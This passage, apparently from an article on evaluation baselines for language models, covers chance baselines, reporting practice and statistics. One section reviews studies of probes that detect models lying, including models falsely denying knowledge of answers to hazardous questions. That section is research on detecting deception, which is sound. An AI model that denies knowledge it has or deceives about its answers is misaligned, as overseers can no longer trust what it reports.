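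Nayan and colleagues also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own judgments below chance, so the models' activity still distinguishes the two classes. Whether that activity reflects awareness of a test depends on how well a classifier could do from the rewritten text alone.

### Lie detection

Lies are especially hard to separate from their wording. In one dataset from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told by language models, the model must say whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. Most of the lies are denials such as "I do not know the answer", from a model that has answered the question correctly elsewhere.

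Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined this dataset with Llama 3.3 70B. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, as do 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that calls every denial a lie catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 7% of the honest answers. Its AUROC is 0.5 + (0.899 − 0.068)/2, or 0.916, without access to the model's activity.

The researchers tested persona directions. They built each one by averaging the model's activity while it played deceptive characters and subtracting the average while it played honest ones. They then measured how far the activity during a new reply pointed in that direction. Their main version scored 0.912, almost the same as the rule about denials.

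A stricter test uses only replies with identical wording, so the text can't be used to tell lies from honest answers. On Llama, 78 lies and 112 honest answers all read "I do not know the answer." Three persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721 on these replies, above 0.5 but below the 0.733 that 2.5% of 1,000 random directions exceeded. If each reply were instead assigned a random score, 2.5% of results would exceed only about 0.58. Random directions can score higher than that because the replies follow different questions, and the model's activity reflects those differences too. A score of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that a persona direction detects lying.

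A different direction did better. Al Zami and colleagues had Claude Opus write questions that the tested model can answer and questions that nobody can answer. They put the same denial after each question, then subtracted the average activity for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones. The table compares this "knowledge direction" with the level that 2.5% of random directions exceed, using lies and honest denials with the same wording. For Gemma, the lies and honest denials share only their opening sentence.

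| Model | Knowledge direction | Level exceeded by 2.5% of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B (only 34 lies) | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The result is clear on two models, marginal on Qwen and absent on Gemma, where there are too few lies to settle the matter. The researchers acknowledge that the questions could still contain clues, because a model lies about questions it can answer and is honest about those it can't. A classifier that reads only the questions would be the right blind baseline here. None of the main detectors is ready for uses that tolerate few false alarms. With thresholds that flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six the researchers checked caught half of the lies on any model.

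Sometimes the instructions, rather than the reply, reveal whether an answer is false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered factual questions both as a normal assistant and as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The false answers can therefore be identified from the system prompt alone. Several earlier probes were trained on data with the same flaw, where the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive.

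To remove the clue, the researchers placed both the true and the false answer after the flat-earther prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed in this setting. But the control introduces another clue, because a flat-earther is less likely to give the true answer. A probe that tracks how expected an answer is would therefore tend to get the labels backwards.

The researchers tested that explanation and two others by building datasets in which each suspected shortcut points to the wrong label. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]", so a probe that tracks whether the model followed instructions will label the wrong answer true. Of the other two datasets, one makes the false answer more probable and the other makes it match a character's private belief. This kind of test can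 reveal even shortcuts that aren't visible in the text, such as the probability the model gives to an answer.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers' new probe passed all three, but its training data included correct answers that broke an instruction, so its success on the square-bracket test is weaker evidence than its success on the other two.

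## What should a report say about its baseline?

Researchers found flaws in several seemingly sound lie detectors by asking what, besides lying, could separate the two sets of answers. An evaluator can ask the same question before running a test, while they can still change the design.

### Choosing the baselines

The first step is to write down a claim narrow enough that a score could contradict it. "The model understands X-rays" is too broad, while "the model answers these questions better when it sees the X-ray" specifies which comparison to make. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies including the US, the UK and the EU, also tells evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they want to measure (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

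The next step is to list whatever else could produce a good score, and to find a baseline for each explanation.

| Claim | What else could explain the score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the subject of a multiple-choice test | Luck, a favourite letter, clues in the options | Best of several guessers, most common label, predictor trained on the options |
| The model uses the image | The question gives away the answer | The same model without the image |
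| Training improved the model | The original model had a poor prompt or an unsuitable scoring program | The original model, properly prompted and scored |
| The agent follows the refund policy | Many tasks reward inaction | An agent that does nothing |
| The model recognises harmful requests | It refuses most requests | Refusing everything |
| The detector reads the model's internal state | The two classes differ in wording | A text classifier trained on the same examples |

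Each baseline should be the strongest one the evaluator can reasonably build. But picking the best of several baselines by their test scores inflates the baseline's score, just as picking the best prompt that way inflates the model's. Podstawski avoided this by naming one method from each family and reporting it on every dataset. Choosing the baseline on separate development questions also avoids the problem.

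Baselines that are language models need suitable prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring all models' answers the same way, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

The last step is to fix these choices before seeing any results, which is hard to do perfectly. Podstawski wrote a protocol before the pilot runs and logged later changes with dates. The rule about naming one method per family was added after looking at interim results, and Podstawski says so in the paper. A researcher who thinks of another explanation after seeing the results should still test it and say when they added it. Adding a baseline late is a much smaller problem than dropping a planned one without saying so.

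### What to report

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Each baseline's value and how the evaluator calculated it | "Chance" could mean a coin toss or the most common label |
| Number of items, options per item and correct answers per label | Readers can recalculate the simple baselines |
| Raw and chance-corrected scores | Readers can compare tests and undo the correction |
| Intervals for the score and for its margin over each baseline | A measured baseline has an error of its own |
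| Number of prompts, seeds and models tried, with all their scores | The best of many attempts is partly luck |
| Number of unreadable answers and refusals, and how they count | They can hide an ability or create a false one |
| Minimum detectable effect, if there is no clear margin | The test may have been too short to find one |
| The result for each item | Others can run paired tests and add baselines later |

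The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record what they changed in each version of a prompt, why they changed it and how the results differed.

How to count unreadable answers depends on the test. In their options-only experiments, Balepur and colleagues gave each one 0.25 points, the expected score of a guess, because the strange prompts probably caused them. Their conclusions also held when they marked these answers wrong. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on models that select papers for literature reviews, argues that papers the model can't classify should count as selected, because a human reviewer will have to read them and leaving them out of the total would hide that work.

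If a language model scores the answers, the report should also give the number of judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* finds that when a single judge rates answers on a scale, part of the error comes from how that judge rates particular systems, and adding questions doesn't reduce it. On four sets of questions, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale, while the median improvement in published papers was 0.28. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, which may have raised the smallest detectable differences. Asking judges to choose between two answers nearly removed the error specific to each judge, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

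### An example

Suppose a paper says "the model scores 56%, above chance". The test has 200 yes-no questions, 54% of the answers are "yes", and 56% is the best result from eight prompts. With some invented details filled in, a full report could read:

> With the best of eight prompts, the model answered 112 of 200 questions correctly (56%; 95% interval 49% to 63%, before allowing for the choice of prompt). The eight prompts averaged 51.5%. A coin toss scores 50% on average, and the best of eight random guessers averages 55%. At least one of the eight guessers would match or beat the model 35% of the time. The answer key has 108 "yes" and 92 "no" answers, so always answering "yes" scores 54%. The model leads that baseline by 2 points (95% interval −4.6 to 8.6; one-sided p = 0.33). Its chance-corrected score is 0.12 against a coin toss and 0.04 against always answering "yes". The model answered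 "yes" to 88 of the 108 "yes" questions and 68 of the 92 "no" questions, so its balanced accuracy is 54%. Every response contained a readable answer. With a single prompt chosen in advance, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true margin of about 9 points over a coin toss. Nobody has checked whether the wording of the questions gives away the answers. These results do not show that the model can do this task, but they do not rule out a modest ability.

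The original sentence was weakly supported even without the other baselines. A single guesser gets 112 or more right 5.2% of the time, just over the usual 5% limit. If the eight prompts are independent, the best of them would need 119 right answers (59.5%) to be significant. If they mostly produce the same answers, the probability that the best one gets 112 or more right by guessing is between 5.2% and 35%, which is still not significant.

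The comparison with always answering "yes" depends on the 44 questions that the model answered "no". It was right on 24 of them and wrong on 20, which is about what a coin toss would give. The evaluator couldn't have calculated this split from the two total scores.

The next step is to test the winning prompt on new questions. If its true accuracy is 56%, about 430 questions would give an 80% chance of showing that it beats a coin toss. Confirming a two-point lead over a program that always answers "yes" would take about 3,400 questions, if the prompt and the program still disagree on 22% of them. It is much easier to write equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions, so that the always-"yes" program also scores 50%.

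### How common is good practice?

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is probably the source of the 16% that Arawjo cites. The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

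Counts of how often papers report chance baselines come from much smaller samples. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) looked at five papers on language models that make predictions from tables, and none compared its results with a majority-class baseline. Zhu and colleagues checked ten agent benchmarks and found that more of them reported human performance than the score of a trivial agent.

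| Practice | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | Bean and colleagues | 16.0% of 445 benchmarks |
| Comparison with people | Bean and colleagues | 32.4% of 445 benchmarks |
| Any measure of uncertainty, in papers that use a model as judge | *Ask Which, Not How Good* | 46–67%, depending on who coded the papers |
| Saying whether the evaluation ran more than once | *Ask Which, Not How Good* | 17–20% |
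| Human or other non-AI baseline | Zhu and colleagues | 6 of 10 agent benchmarks |
| Trivial agent | Zhu and colleagues | 1 of 10 agent benchmarks |
| Majority-class baseline | Gorla and Puduppully | 0 of 5 papers |

Even the one benchmark with a trivial agent is a generous case, since the "agent" was a search engine.

Many published scores also lack the information needed to repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and other sources. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, usually the sampling temperature or the maximum length of a response. The form's field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that nobody preregisters, because the system fills in most fields from existing databases,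 which may not record such links.

Checklists could help, but their requirements are sometimes too weak. *BetterBench* (2024), which grades benchmarks, gives full marks on one criterion to any benchmark that states the random performance for all its tasks. A yes-no benchmark could meet that criterion by reporting 50%, even if always answering "no" would score 95%.

### What software can do

Most of the statistics now take little work. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table of per-item results and calculates intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons. It can also resample whole clusters and estimate how many items a comparison needs. The library reads the output of two common evaluation tools, so an evaluator may need only a few lines of code.

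For example, Chandrahas compared nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correcting for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Only total scores were available, so the analysis had to treat the models' results as independent. With results for each question, more of the gaps might have been significant.

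None of the paper's functions builds a chance baseline, but the evaluator can add one to the table as another model. For a program that always answers "yes", the evaluator adds one row per question, with a 1 where the correct answer is "yes" and a 0 elsewhere. The library can then compare the program with the real model using McNemar's test. The same method works for a predictor that sees only the answer options.

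The library's default interval for the difference between two models is a bootstrap interval, which is often too narrow on short tests. Its default sample-size formula assumes that both scores are uncertain, so it gives about twice the number of questions needed to compare a model with a known 25% baseline. The library also can't correct for prompts that the evaluator tried and left out of the table.

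### Do rescaled scores clarify or confuse?

Rescaling makes it easier to compare tests with different baselines, but a rescaled score can mislead readers who don't know which baseline it uses. Gorla and Puduppully tested Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, on 165 datasets. The table gives four of their results, with a column for scores rescaled so that always predicting the majority class scores 0.

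| Dataset | Accuracy | Majority class | Rescaled from majority class | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke prediction | 94.9% | 94.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Space missions | 90.4% | 90.3% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Bank loans | 87.7% | 91.9% | −0.52 | 0.11 |
| Uber trips | 84.5% | 93.2% | −1.28 | 0.17 |

On the Uber data, the corrected score of −1.28 suggests a disastrous result, while kappa suggests a weak but real ability. The −1.28 is so low mainly because a baseline of 93.2% leaves little room for improvement. Gorla and Puduppully conclude from results like these that the model learned little beyond predicting the most common class. The stroke data fit that conclusion, but the positive kappas on the other three datasets suggest that the model can partly tell the classes apart, even where always giving the most common answer would be more accurate.

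Faults in a dataset may also put a score of 100% out of reach, as *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) points out. If the highest possible score on a four-option test is 95%, a model that scores 90% has covered 93% of the distance from guessing to the maximum. The usual formula gives 87% because it assumes a maximum of 100%.

A report should give raw scores first, with the baseline beside them. Rescaled scores are a useful addition, especially when averaging over several tests, as long as the report names the baseline.

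### Does every multiple-choice score need an options-only result?

Balepur and colleagues suggest reporting options-only results alongside the usual scores, as a stronger alternative to the majority-class baseline. These results need careful interpretation, because in their experiments a model that did well without the question had sometimes worked out what the question was. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score may also understate what a model knows, since it may know the answers to many of the questions it could have guessed from the options.

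A benchmark's makers can train a predictor on the options once and publish its score for everyone to use. The prompted version has to be repeated for new models, because stronger ones may use clues that earlier ones missed. Repeating it is worthwhile if a paper claims that a score measures knowledge or reasoning. It matters less if a paper only ranks models, since removing clues has usually changed the order very little, though the few studies of this mostly cover older models.

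### How much effort does a baseline deserve when the model is far above it?

Published advice differs on when to include baselines that don't use language models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends comparisons with traditional methods wherever possible. *LLM4SCREENLIT* considers baselines without language models unnecessary if a study only compares language models or prompts with each other. This is reasonable for the comparison itself, because subtracting the same baseline from two scores doesn't change the difference between them. But a comparison between two models doesn't show whether the better one is any good, which readers often want to know.

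A model may score far above guessing but no better than a stronger baseline, as Tabula-8B did on the stroke data. The important margin is over the best score that a plausible rival explanation could produce.

The random and majority-class baselines take minutes to calculate, so there is little excuse for leaving them out. Training a predictor on part of the prompt takes more work, but is worth it when its score could plausibly come close to the model's. For a model that solves 90% of a set of hard programming tasks with thorough tests, building a better guesser would be a waste of time, but running an agent that does nothing is still a quick way to check the scoring program. Zhu and colleagues spend two sentences on such an agent in their example report for BIRD, a test of writing database queries, and it scores 0%.
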